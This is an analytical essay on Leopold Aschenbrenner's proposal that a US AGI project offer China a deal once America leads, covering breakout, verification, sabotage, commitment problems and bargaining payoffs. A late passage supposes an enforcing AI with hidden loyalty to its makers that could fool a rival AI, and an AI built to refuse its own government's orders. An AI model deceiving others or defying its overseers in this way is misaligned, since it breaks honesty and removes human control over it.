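# Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal to offer China a deal from an American AGI project

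## What Aschenbrenner proposed

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner sketched a bargain between the United States and China over superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than the best humans across nearly all fields. He described it in Situational Awareness, a 165-page essay on the future of AI. Once it was clear that the United States would build superintelligence first, Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the civilian benefits. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. The essay also sketched a second bargain for a much wider group of countries, including non-democracies.

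Aschenbrenner was in his early twenties when he made the proposal. He grew up in Germany, graduated from Columbia University at 19 as valedictorian, and joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than the people supervising them. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, a charge he disputes. His essay is about 50,000 words long and has five chapters, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). Fortune (2025) wrote that he intended it as the AI era's "Long Telegram", after the 1946 cable in which the diplomat George Kennan warned Washington about the Soviet Union. He now runs a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, that bets on the essay's forecasts.

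### The ideas behind the offer

The offer depends on Aschenbrenner's argument, in the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", that a country with superintelligence will have military dominance over any country without it. He argues that billions of automated scientists and engineers could develop a century's worth of military technology in less than a decade. He draws a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had a technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years in sensors, guided munitions and stealth. The coalition crushed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, it lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000.

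Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could open a gap of that kind, and that even a nuclear arsenal would not close it. In his account, better sensors would find the submarines, swarms of tiny drones would disable the launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile. This is conjecture. He grants that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction will slow progress, but argues that a decisive advantage does not require godlike technology.

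Aschenbrenner thinks a year or two matters so much because he expects an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress once AI systems automate AI research. He gave some figures in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Algorithms were improving by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. If the labs can run the equivalent of 100 million automated researchers, and this makes research ten times faster, a single year brings five orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress, a factor of 100,000. A two-month lead is then worth what a twenty-month lead used to be worth.

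The tenfold figure was a guess, and his latest estimate of the present speed-up is well below it. In a November 2026 letter to investors, he estimated that algorithmic progress was running at two to three times its old pace and AI progress overall at 1.5 to 2 times, according to 晓静's summary for Tencent, *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (2026). He expects the acceleration to continue, with about three years' worth of progress in 2027.

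Aschenbrenner did not believe the American government would leave such a technology to start-ups. In the essay's next chapter, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the government would have begun some form of effort to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work that people can do). He called this effort the Project. He expected the leading labs to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

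Aschenbrenner did not think the government had to nationalise the AI labs outright. He suggested that the labs and cloud companies might have roughly the same relationship with the Defense Department as Boeing or Lockheed Martin. In the interview with Patel, he compared the arrangement to Operation Warp Speed, the public-private push for COVID-19 vaccines. He wanted the state involved mostly because he thought no private company could keep Chinese intelligence out and no chief executive should command such a powerful weapon.

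He wanted an inner alliance of democracies around the Project, modeled on the Quebec Agreement of 1943. As he describes it, Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed to pool their countries' resources to develop nuclear weapons, and not to use them against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. Britain would bring DeepMind, Google's London-based AI lab. Japan and South Korea would bring their part of the chip supply chain, and NATO countries would bring a broader industrial base. These allies would help build superintelligence and act as a check on how America used it. Countries outside the alliance would get an offer instead.

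### The terms

Aschenbrenner described his offer in two chapters of the essay and again in the interview, and the terms vary. In the table, "compute" means computing power, chiefly advanced chips in data centres, and "dual-use" applications have both civilian and military value. The interview has two rows because he discussed China and other countries separately.

| Statement | Recipient | Timing | What America gives | What the other side gives | Enforcement |
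|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, "The Free World Must Prevail" | China and other adversaries | Once it is clear that the US will "decisively win" | Noninterference in their affairs; a share in the peaceful benefits | Acceptance of nonproliferation and safety norms | No mechanism given; American military power in the nuclear parallel |
| Situational Awareness, "The Project" | A broad group of countries, including non-democracies | None given | A share in the peaceful benefits; a commitment not to use superintelligence offensively against them | No superintelligence projects of their own; safety commitments on deployment; restrictions on dual-use applications | American enforcement of nonproliferation "if necessary" |
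| Interview with Patel, on China | China | Once the democratic coalition is clearly well ahead | No use of superintelligence against China; freedom to do what it wants; shared benefits; a "slice of the galaxy" | A permitted ratio of compute; an end to the arms race; a US-led world order | "Opposing AIs" |
| Interview with Patel, on the second tier | Countries such as the United Arab Emirates | None given | Civilian applications, and help in using them | No extreme military uses | A deal similar to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

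The largest difference is in how much AI the other side may keep. A country that accepts the wider offer gives up its own superintelligence project. In the spoken version, China seems to keep some capacity, since a ratio of compute that it is "allowed to have" implies a limit above zero. Aschenbrenner does not say what China could do within that limit. He may have meant only enough chips for civilian AI, or he may have meant a smaller Chinese superintelligence that a larger American one holds in check, which would fit the phrase "opposing AIs" and the promise of a lasting share of the cosmos. On the second reading, the deal with China is closer to arms control between two armed powers than to nonproliferation, the word he uses in the essay.

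I would not lean too hard on the ratio.

He was speaking off the cuff, and he said "or whatever" right after mentioning the opposing AIs. But another part of the interview gives some idea of what he could accept. Discussing the risk that Gulf states might seize a quarter of the world's AI compute, he told Patel that a 3:1 ratio was not comfortable. The smaller party could still run the equivalent of 33 million very capable scientists, perhaps enough to design new bioweapons. If 3:1 is too close for the Gulf, China's permitted share would presumably have to be well below a quarter.

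The American promises also differ. In the essay, Aschenbrenner offers China noninterference, which, read literally, would rule out political pressure and covert action as well as attack. The wider offer contains only a promise not to use superintelligence offensively, and a government could keep that promise while still interfering a great deal. He also does not say what China's "affairs" include. Beijing counts Taiwan among them, while Aschenbrenner, in the same chapter, calls Taiwan a free neighbouring nation that China aims to crush.

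Aschenbrenner would have America wait until it has a clear lead before making the offer to China and other adversaries. He argues that a rival who still hopes to win has too much to gain from cheating. In the interview he added that such a lead requires America to have locked down its labs' secrets and built a data-centre cluster drawing 100 gigawatts. Earlier in the interview he had dated a cluster of that size to 2030, the year by which he expected superintelligence, so the China offer would come very late in the race. He doesn't require a clear lead for the wider offer to other countries. That offer could in principle be made immediately, and an early date would suit it better because it is meant to reduce those countries' incentive to start their own projects.

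He nevertheless applies the label "Atoms for Peace" to both, after the programme the United States announced in 1953 to offer other countries help with civilian nuclear technology. In the Project chapter, he models the wider offer on that programme, along with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. In the interview, he calls the deal with China "an Atoms for Peace arrangement". The label suits a country like the Emirates, which would trade an option it has barely begun to pursue for help it could use, but it suits China less well because he expects China to be running a formidable AGI effort of its own by then.

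### What he left open

The proposal takes up a few paragraphs of a very long essay and a few minutes of talk, and it leaves out most of what a negotiator would need. Aschenbrenner never says what the "peaceful benefits" are. They could be medicines, cheap energy, access to AI systems that run on American servers, or a share of the income. He does seem to exclude data centres, so the Emirates would get only the products. He told Patel that the big clusters must stay in the United States or allied democracies, because an authoritarian host could steal the model or seize the machines.

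He gives no quantities either, and the order of events is awkward. In the Project chapter, he expects national security to dominate at first, with private companies developing civilian uses after the initial danger has passed, much as Boeing built long-range bombers for the military before it built the 707. Other countries would therefore give up their superintelligence projects at the start, in exchange for goods that would arrive later and belong to private companies rather than the government that promised them. Patel raised a domestic version of this problem, asking what people outside the Project would have to trade with those who owned the robots and fusion reactors. Aschenbrenner replied that distribution was a whole other issue. "I don't know," he said. "That'll be rough."

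It is equally unclear who would decide on the shares. It might be the president, Congress or the inner allies. Under the Quebec model, the allies' right of consent covered the use of weapons, not the division of wealth. Aschenbrenner names the atomic agency as a precedent but proposes no equivalent for AI, so his plan has no inspector, no procedure for disputed findings and no stated penalty for a breach. "Opposing AIs" might do the inspecting, but he does not say who would build them or why both governments would accept their reports. When Patel began to ask whether China would get a credible promise, Aschenbrenner answered that AIs would help with enforcement, and the two moved on.

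The proposal sets a direction for American policy but leaves out most of the terms that would determine whether the offer appeals to China. Some vagueness is reasonable in an essay about events several years away.

### The forecast and the advice

Aschenbrenner says his main claim about the Project is descriptive. He thinks it will happen whether anyone likes it or not. He recommends the offers rather than predicting them. He writes that America "should" offer to share the benefits, and he treats the international coalition as a "free variable" that his forecast does not settle. A reader can therefore accept or reject the forecast and the offers separately.

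The deal depends partly on the project, because someone has to be in a position to make the promises. A government that controls the country's only superintelligence can promise not to use it against China. If the government instead regulated several competing companies, it would first need the power to hold them to its promises and make them share what they own.

By late 2026 the United States had no such project. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a scorecard on a personal blog, reported that as of 21 May the labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and no coalition of democracies had formed. Government involvement had grown in other ways. Defence contracting was expanding, and in November 2025 the Trump administration, using language that recalled the Manhattan Project, launched the Genesis Mission, which set the Energy Department's national laboratories to work on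 AI-driven science. At the end of October 2026, Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) was still calling for the state to take over the companies. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs into 2028, so it has not failed yet.

His technical forecasts have fared better so far than the political half of the essay, which includes the offers. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes a New Yorker profile that credits Aschenbrenner with foreseeing AI infrastructure spending on the scale of the American defence budget, Chinese spying on AI companies, and AI that outperforms PhDs at intellectual tasks. On the Gulf, the US government has done the opposite of what he advised. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, it authorised 70,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips for the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company HUMAIN, and a large data-centre campus is being built in the Emirates.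 A country that can buy the hardware has less reason to accept restrictions in return for the products.

Aschenbrenner does not appear to have restated or revised either offer since June 2024. His longest recent statement is the investor letter of November 2026, and coverage of it has centred on the pace of AI and the state of his fund, which lost 65% in the third quarter. The letter also shortens his timeline, which bears on the China offer. He expected superintelligence by 2030 in the essay but now expects it in 2028, as Dina (2026) reports in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. If he still thinks the deal must wait until an American victory is certain, that leaves about two years to win the lead, write the terms and persuade Beijing to sign.

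## Why he would wait for a clear American lead, and the case for dealing earlier

Aschenbrenner would wait to offer China a deal because he thinks no earlier deal would last. His reasoning depends on three claims: close rivals would be too tempted to break a treaty, the United States can get about two years ahead, and China would bargain rather than attack once it saw it had lost. The last claim is the weakest, and much of the evidence against it comes from Aschenbrenner himself.

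### Would an early treaty collapse?

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that a government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also believe that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind for good. Each side would therefore be tempted to abandon the agreement, openly or in secret, and run its own intelligence explosion before the other could respond. He calls this "breakout", a term from arms control.

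He explained the idea to Patel using nuclear disarmament as an example. Suppose two powers cut their arsenals from 60,000 warheads to 10,000. If one of them cheats and builds 20,000, each can still destroy the other, and a rogue state that builds its first bomb is still far outnumbered. If they had cut to zero, a single hidden bomb would upset the balance. Aschenbrenner thinks an agreement to slow down just short of superintelligence would be like the agreement at zero, because a country that got three months ahead could win outright. His other example is Germany in the 1930s, which quickly built a modern air force while its neighbours had barely any.

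This argument depends on his belief that a few months would be decisive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent attacker. If Fearon is right, existing arsenals would stabilize an AI treaty in the same way as the 10,000 warheads in Aschenbrenner's example. A country that cheated would gain something but would still face ruinous retaliation if it attacked.

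Patel objected that AI is easier to police than warheads. A state can hide bombs in submarines, bunkers and mountains, but a 100-gigawatt data centre is fixed in place, visible to satellites and vulnerable to cruise missiles. Aschenbrenner didn't dispute this, but replied that this vulnerability makes the period more dangerous, because a country that is falling behind has an obvious target.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, also doubts that breakout would be so easy to hide. He admits he has no foolproof monitoring plan, but he thinks hardly anyone has looked for one, and that anyone who believed anything like Aschenbrenner's forecast would be crazy not to try very hard. If cooperation proves impossible, he expects American unwillingness to be the cause more than Chinese unwillingness. The United States might insist on staying ahead while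 China demanded equality. Waiting would not resolve this disagreement, because a bigger lead would help the United States impose its terms without making them easier for Beijing to accept.

A harder problem for monitoring is that satellites can find a data centre but cannot show what its chips are doing, so inspectors would have to look inside. Aschenbrenner raised this problem himself when discussing data centres in the Gulf. He told Patel that training a new model is hard to distinguish from running an existing one for customers, partly because reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) looks a lot like ordinary use. He also expects the automated researchers of the intelligence explosion to run on the huge fleets of chips that companies will have bought to serve customers.

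In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often expose military secrets too. Katzke and Futerman concede that this probably rules out arms control for AI in general. They are more hopeful about a ban on superintelligence projects, because those would need the largest data centres, which governments could keep separate from the machines that run military AI. Inspectors could then check compliance without learning much else. Katzke and Futerman grant in a footnote that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, could undermine this approach. Rendall and colleagues expect algorithms to eventually improve enough for people to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Inspecting the largest sites might therefore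 sustain a ban for some years, but not permanently.

Katzke and Futerman also dispute how tempting it would be to cheat. They model the choice between racing and restraint as a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. Their illustrative payoffs for one side, arranged to fit their verbal description of the game, are these:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
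|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one in nine, about 11%. With those payoffs, the treaty would hold even if inspectors were quite bad at their job.

The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to winning the race alone. At 9, each side must be more than 50% confident in the other. At 10 or more, no amount of confidence makes restraint the better choice, which is roughly how Aschenbrenner sees the matter. Much of the disagreement about treaties is therefore about how good an American victory would be. Katzke and Futerman set the value low because the winner would have to avoid a war, keep control of its own superintelligence, and stop the few people in charge of it from taking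 over the country. Aschenbrenner worries about all three problems, but he thinks a healthy lead would give America time to deal with them.

Fear of a rival can lead a country to race even when it thinks winning would be dangerous. In another of their examples, Washington believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. It decides to build anyway because it believes that holding back carries a 20% risk that China will build it, which it considers just as bad. To change that decision, a treaty would have to bring the risk of China building superintelligence below 10%.

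### Could America get two years ahead?

Aschenbrenner wants a lead of about two years because he expects the Project to use part of it for safety work. It might pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to check its safety methods, or move much of its computing power to alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He thinks that with a lead of two months, it would race ahead without doing either.

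When he wrote the essay, he thought the United States could achieve such a lead. He argued that better algorithms might soon be worth as much to the American labs as a data centre ten or even a hundred times larger. He expected China to compete well on hardware. By his estimate, Huawei's AI chips were only two to three times worse than Nvidia's for the money, and in a decade China had built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. The American advantage was therefore mostly in ideas, and he thought an insider could pass on the key ones in an hour-long call.

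He did not expect the labs to keep those ideas secret. "We're probably going to live in the bad world," he told Patel. When Patel asked why he was so confident, he softened the claim slightly and said that it just wasn't happening. The China offer depends on secure labs, so he was recommending a plan whose main condition he did not expect to be met. He had no alternative offer for a close race.

Later events have not made a clear American lead look easier to achieve. The Chinese spying that the New Yorker credits him with foreseeing counts against his plan. He also praised American controls on chip exports, but Rendall and colleagues report that Washington has since loosened them repeatedly, for example by letting Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They say AI development lacks the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

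Aschenbrenner concluded from a comparison in 2024 that a Chinese company had matched OpenAI's GPT-4 a little over a year after its release. If America builds superintelligence in 2028, as he now expects, a two-year lead would mean that China could not build or steal it before 2030.

The lead would also have to be clear to both governments, and a lead in AI is much harder to measure than a lead in missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that tests of AI systems are imprecise and often misleading, so the two governments could easily disagree about who is ahead. And the better the Americans guard their best model, the less Beijing knows about the lead that is supposed to persuade it to give up. China could see a 100-gigawatt data centre, but Aschenbrenner thinks China might outbuild America in data centres.

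Advertising the plan could shrink the lead too. The political commentator Richard Hanania argues that Chinese officials often take their ideas from the West. He cites the one-child policy, which drew on Western alarm about overpopulation, and the case of He Jiankui, the scientist who made the first gene-edited baby. China could have treated He Jiankui as a pioneer of genetic supremacy, but it imprisoned him for three years after an outcry among Western ethicists. Hanania worries less about Xi Jinping reading Aschenbrenner than about Washington adopting Aschenbrenner's view of AI as a military matter and Beijing copying Washington. He thinks the labs should tighten their security quietly. According to Hanania, Aschenbrenner acknowledged the trade-off and hoped that more Americans than Chinese would read his work.

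American politicians have since moved some way towards that view. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI, wins. So far there is little public sign that the idea has spread as Hanania feared. Writing in October 2026, Rendall and colleagues found that China was not obviously talking or behaving as if it wanted to beat America to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says almost all the talk of a Chinese race comes from people linked to the United States. China may be hiding its effort or may start one later. But if it isn't racing, America has less reason to fear breakout than Aschenbrenner assumed, and more time to negotiate.

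### Would China bargain or attack?

In the essay, Aschenbrenner reasons that Chinese leaders will know they cannot win and that their only option is therefore to negotiate. But he then warns of "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage Western efforts, which he hopes the offer will prevent. In a footnote, he adds that every country in the race will have a big incentive to disable its enemies' data centres before one of them gains an irreversible lead.

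He told Patel that this incentive would be strongest when the leading country had superhuman AI running in a data centre but not yet the robots and weapons that the AI could help it build. An attacker who destroyed the data centre at that point could wipe out the lead. Aschenbrenner's offer would probably reach Beijing at about the same time, when an American victory was in sight but not yet secure.

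Patel asked why China wouldn't invade Taiwan, which makes the chips America needs, or blow up a data centre in Arizona. Aschenbrenner agreed that it might, and said it could attack a data centre without leaving proof of who did it. He proposed threatening nuclear retaliation, as Eisenhower and Kennedy had done to protect West Berlin. He called this "a terrible option" but said it would be the only one. He had less to suggest about Taiwan. He said an invasion looked appealing, compared the situation to a Cold War in which all the world's uranium was in Berlin, and added, "God help us all." Mowshowitz adds that China might invade for ordinary nationalist reasons, whatever happens to the chips.

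A nuclear threat is also a poor defence against hackers and disloyal employees. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe how a rival could start with them. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.) Spies would first learn what to target. Insiders could then tamper with the training data, or hackers could quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performed worse than expected. If that failed, the rival could openly attack the cooling systems or nearby power plants and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the buildings. Putting a data centre underground would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would not stop insiders.

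"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, concludes that any country seeking a monopoly on superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Like Aschenbrenner, they have a low opinion of treaties, and they argue that a pause without verification or the threat of force would be ineffective. But they think a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would not escape the standoff, because satellites would easily spot it and China would not wait for the Americans to be ready to dictate terms.

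Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion by considering three reasons a rival might leave an American project alone. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then America would have no Chinese effort to race against. America might hide its progress, but that is unlikely for a project of that size. Or China might expect to win. The clear lead Aschenbrenner wants would remove this last reason, since its purpose is to convince Beijing that it will lose.

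Brakel (2024) goes further in *Panda vs. Eagle*, saying that China and Russia will "likely" take pre-emptive military action if they think America is about to gain a decisive advantage. Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, offers little evidence for this, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Rendall and colleagues note that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks might not stop a project, and that it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. But they also recall that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would be most likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

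Covert sabotage by China is more plausible than open war, because it costs less and Beijing can deny it. Aschenbrenner evidently agrees, since he told Patel that America should be preparing a version of Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, to use against China's AI project. If Chinese sabotage works, it may prevent a clear American lead from ever appearing. If it fails, Beijing will have to accept the lead or do something more violent.

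The offer is meant to make accepting the American lead more attractive, but Mowshowitz doubts that China would see this as in its interests. He thinks the deal would humiliate China by confirming America in first place, and would require China to trust the Americans on many levels. He would still make the offer if America ever got that far ahead, but he thinks it is no more likely to lead to a settlement than trying to cooperate sooner.

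### What could come earlier

A war game about the race to advanced AI suggests that the promise of noninterference would be more useful before the lead is clear. In the game, which Katzke and Futerman cite, players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Its designers think countries in that position will feel justified in attacking because no existing treaty protects their autonomy once a rival deploys the technology. Players' choices are weak evidence of what a government facing nuclear war would do. Still, the designers' explanation is plausible, and it implies that Aschenbrenner would make one of his most useful promises too late. An early promise would help only if Beijing believed America would keep it after winning.

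Other agreements would require less trust. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the great powers tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular provocations, build data centres far from cities, and allow some transparency about what happens inside them. Neither side would have to stop its AI programme, so neither would gain much by breaking the rules. By Aschenbrenner's own test, these agreements are more like the cut to 10,000 warheads than the cut to zero.

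Some people in Beijing have been willing to discuss such things. Brakel names Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Xue Lan, who leads the state's expert committee on AI governance. Both have warned that reckless AI development could threaten humanity. In June 2024 Xi sent Yao a letter praising his work, and the next month Xi raised AI risk at a meeting of the party's Central Committee. Brakel also names opponents of restraint, including the science and technology minister, Yin Hejun, but judged at the time that the cautious side was winning.

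The two governments had already begun to talk without waiting for a clear American lead. In November 2023 their representatives shared a stage at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Two weeks later Joe Biden and Xi met in San Francisco and agreed to open a channel for talks on AI. Contact continued at a conference in South Korea the following May. Brakel called this coordination promising but fragile, and it put no limit on what either country could build.

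## Whether China could trust the promises and accept the terms

Under Aschenbrenner's proposal, China would give up its best chance of matching the United States in return for American promises not to use superintelligence against it, not to interfere in its affairs, and to share the benefits. Washington would have to keep these promises for decades, under presidents who had not made them, while China grew weaker by comparison. Even if every president kept them, China would still have to accept being second to the United States.

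### Why good intentions would not be enough

Political scientists call the first difficulty a commitment problem. A bargain that both sides would prefer to a fight fails because one of them cannot bind itself to keep its word later. The classic account is James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon reasons that because war is wasteful, there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. He argues that rational leaders miss it mainly because they hide or exaggerate their strength and because no higher authority makes them honour agreements.

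The closest case to Aschenbrenner's is preventive war, in which a country attacks a rival before the rival grows too strong. Fearon models it as a dispute that two states settle again in every period. The rising state would win a war today with probability *p*₁ and, from the next period on, with a higher probability *p*₂. Both states value the next period at a fraction *δ* of the present one, and war costs the declining state *c*. The declining state does better to attack now whenever

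*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)²

This holds even if the rising state concedes everything in the first period. If the coming shift in power is large enough, those concessions can't make up for what that state will demand once it is stronger.

The declining state in this model attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept", as Fearon puts it, not because it expects an invasion. An American promise not to attack would therefore leave much of China's worry unaddressed. The two states in the model also understand each other's motives perfectly, so Chinese leaders could believe that an American president was sincere and still turn the offer down.

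Fearon gives the example of Russia before 1914, when Germany and Austria feared its growing army. Russia might have wanted to prevent an attack by promising restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. A stronger Russia would have pushed harder in the Balkans whatever its leaders had originally intended, because Austria would have had to give way.

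The limit on China's computing power makes the problem worse, because computing power is itself a source of strength. Fearon describes a similar problem from 1939, when Stalin wanted some tiny Finnish islands, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. If China accepted a small fixed share of the world's AI chips, it would likewise give up some of its means of resisting the next demand. Powell (2006) argues that preventive war and the other commitment problems Fearon describes share one basic mechanism. The China offer would combine both kinds of problem, since new technology would shift power towards America and the terms of the deal would then shift it further.

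Countries ordinarily keep treaties partly because they lose trade and military cooperation if they break them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, points out that a country with a decisive advantage could ignore those losses. The essay estimates a more than 50% chance that a country developing superintelligence alone would gain such an advantage.

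### What would hold America to each promise

China's best protection against an American attack would be its nuclear weapons. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, lists reasons why even a superintelligence might fail to disarm a nuclear power. Governments can cut their command systems off from outside networks to protect them from hackers. Tiny drones sent to block the launchers would probably miss some, which could leave dozens of warheads ready to fire back. But Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome such an arsenal. If he is right, China would have no way to enforce the American promise not to attack. China would need that promise less if its arsenal could withstand superintelligence.

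Nuclear weapons would do little to enforce noninterference. Beijing could not plausibly threaten nuclear war over a hacked ministry or money sent to dissidents. It could threaten to restrict trade, but that threat would weaken over time if Situational Awareness is right about the economy. Aschenbrenner thinks growth in the leading countries could reach tens of percent a year, so that within a decade at most their output would be far larger than everyone else's.

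The promise to share benefits would be the easiest to break quietly. Washington could delay deliveries, raise prices or supply older models while claiming to honour the agreement. China's risk would depend largely on the form the benefits took, because Washington could quickly switch off AI services that ran on American servers but could not take back the formula for a drug that Chinese factories were already making.

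Aschenbrenner has some faith in American institutions. He told Patel that the country's checks and balances had survived more than 200 years of technological revolutions, and that he would program AIs to follow the Constitution, much as generals must refuse unlawful orders. Courts and Congress might well stop a president who wanted to break the deal against their wishes. But they would not protect China if they also wanted to break it, and China has no say in their decisions.

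When Patel doubted the promise, Aschenbrenner's only answer was that AIs would help enforce it. If Americans built the enforcing AI, Chinese engineers would have to make sure it had no hidden loyalty to its makers. If each country built its own, China's would presumably be weaker, and the American one might fool it. Either AI would need to see inside the American data centres that Aschenbrenner wants to seal against Chinese spies. It would also need the power to stop any violation of the promise it found, and the Americans would have to be unable to retrain or replace it.

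The LessWrong essay suggests two more specific mechanisms. Better lie detectors could show whether leaders meant to keep the treaties they signed, or a superintelligence could be unwilling to help its own country disempower others. By Fearon's reasoning, lie detectors would not solve the problem, because even a president who was sincere when signing, or a successor, would have good reason to reconsider once China was weaker. An AI that refused to take part would do more, because it would limit what America could do. But Washington would have to build its most powerful weapon to disobey its orders on a question of national security, and then prove to Beijing that it had done so. Methods for inspecting a model's goals are not yet good enough to provide that proof.

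### How a bigger lead could spoil the deal

These problems interact. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China values the deal at 60 if America keeps it and at 0 if America breaks it. If China refuses, it races on or sabotages the American project. It values a successful refusal at 100, because it would escape American dominance altogether, and a failed one at 0. China signs if the value of the deal times the chance that America keeps it is higher than 100 times the chance that refusal succeeds.

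| American lead and terms | Chance America keeps the deal | Value of signing | Chance refusal succeeds | Value of refusing | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short lead | 70% | 42 | 40% | 40 | Signs, barely |
| Long lead | 20% | 12 | 15% | 15 | Refuses |
| Overwhelming lead | 10% | 6 | 2% | 2 | Signs |
| Long lead, a third of the benefits on signing | 20% | 28 | 15% | 15 | Signs |
| Long lead, China keeps some capacity | 50% | 30 | 25% | 25 | Signs |

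Moving from a short lead to a long one makes refusal much less attractive, as Aschenbrenner expects, and its value falls from 40 to 15. But the value of signing falls even further, from 42 to 12, because China has lost most of its means of punishing a breach. With these payoffs, China signs only when the chance that America keeps the deal is more than five-thirds of the chance that refusal succeeds. A growing lead therefore helps only if it reduces China's confidence that refusal will succeed by a larger proportion than it reduces China's confidence that America will keep the deal.

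If America had an overwhelming lead, China would sign a deal it expected America to break, because the alternative would be hopeless. That may be close to what Aschenbrenner has in mind when he says Chinese leaders will know they cannot win. Signing would be a surrender, with some chance of good treatment afterwards.

The result for the long lead is easily reversed. If a failed sabotage attempt brought retaliation that reduced China's payoff by 10, refusing would be worth 6.5 instead of 15, and China would sign after all. Threats can therefore partly substitute for trust, provided that Beijing believes them and Washington can tell who attacked it.

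Early benefits help because China doesn't have to trust America to deliver them later. In the fourth row, China receives 20 of the 60 on signing, and only the remaining 40 depends on American good faith. Deliveries would have to keep pace with Chinese concessions, because if the goods arrived before China gave anything up, it could take them and still refuse. Fearon's inequality limits how much early benefits can help, because the later losses may be larger than anything America could hand over at the start.

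Leaving China with some capacity works because China can still respond. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain from giving away some of its new strength, since this can spare it an attack. European powers once had a similar practice called "compensation", in which they let rivals make gains after one of them had taken territory. For AI, compensation might mean giving China a larger share of chips or its own copy of some advanced systems. The chips would also help China cheat, so the chance of successful refusal rises to 25% in the last row. If it rose above 30%, China would refuse again.

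Computing power has an advantage over land here because the two sides can divide it finely. In further work that Fearon describes in a footnote, strategic territory leads to war only when the smallest possible transfer causes a sudden jump in the military odds. Two countries could trade chips and inspections in small steps, with little risk to either side at each step. During an intelligence explosion, though, even a small difference in chips might cause such a jump, which is another reason to begin the exchange well before then.

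### Accepting second place

The example values the deal only by what China receives, but pride and history would also affect China's decision. Official Chinese history treats the century before 1949 as one of humiliation by foreign powers with better technology, and the Communist Party claims credit for ending it. If the shame of formal inferiority cut the value of the deal from 60 to 50, China would refuse even in the first row, because accepting would be worth 35 and refusing 40.

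In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that Beijing will not agree to any deal that puts it permanently in second place, and they think this is decisive. Writing in October 2026, soon after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development of the most advanced AI, they propose a mutual "pacing" deal in which both countries slow down. They think Washington must be ready to threaten China with "throttling" to get it, and chips are the obvious thing to restrict. They would use this pressure to reach a shared limit, whereas Aschenbrenner would use the American lead to make China accept a lower limit than America's.

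Even a mutual slowdown could leave China behind, because the gap would remain if both countries slowed by the same amount while America was ahead. A deal that met Goldstein and Salib's condition would probably need to set the same limit for both countries, at a level China could still reach, and American politicians would have to accept China catching up.

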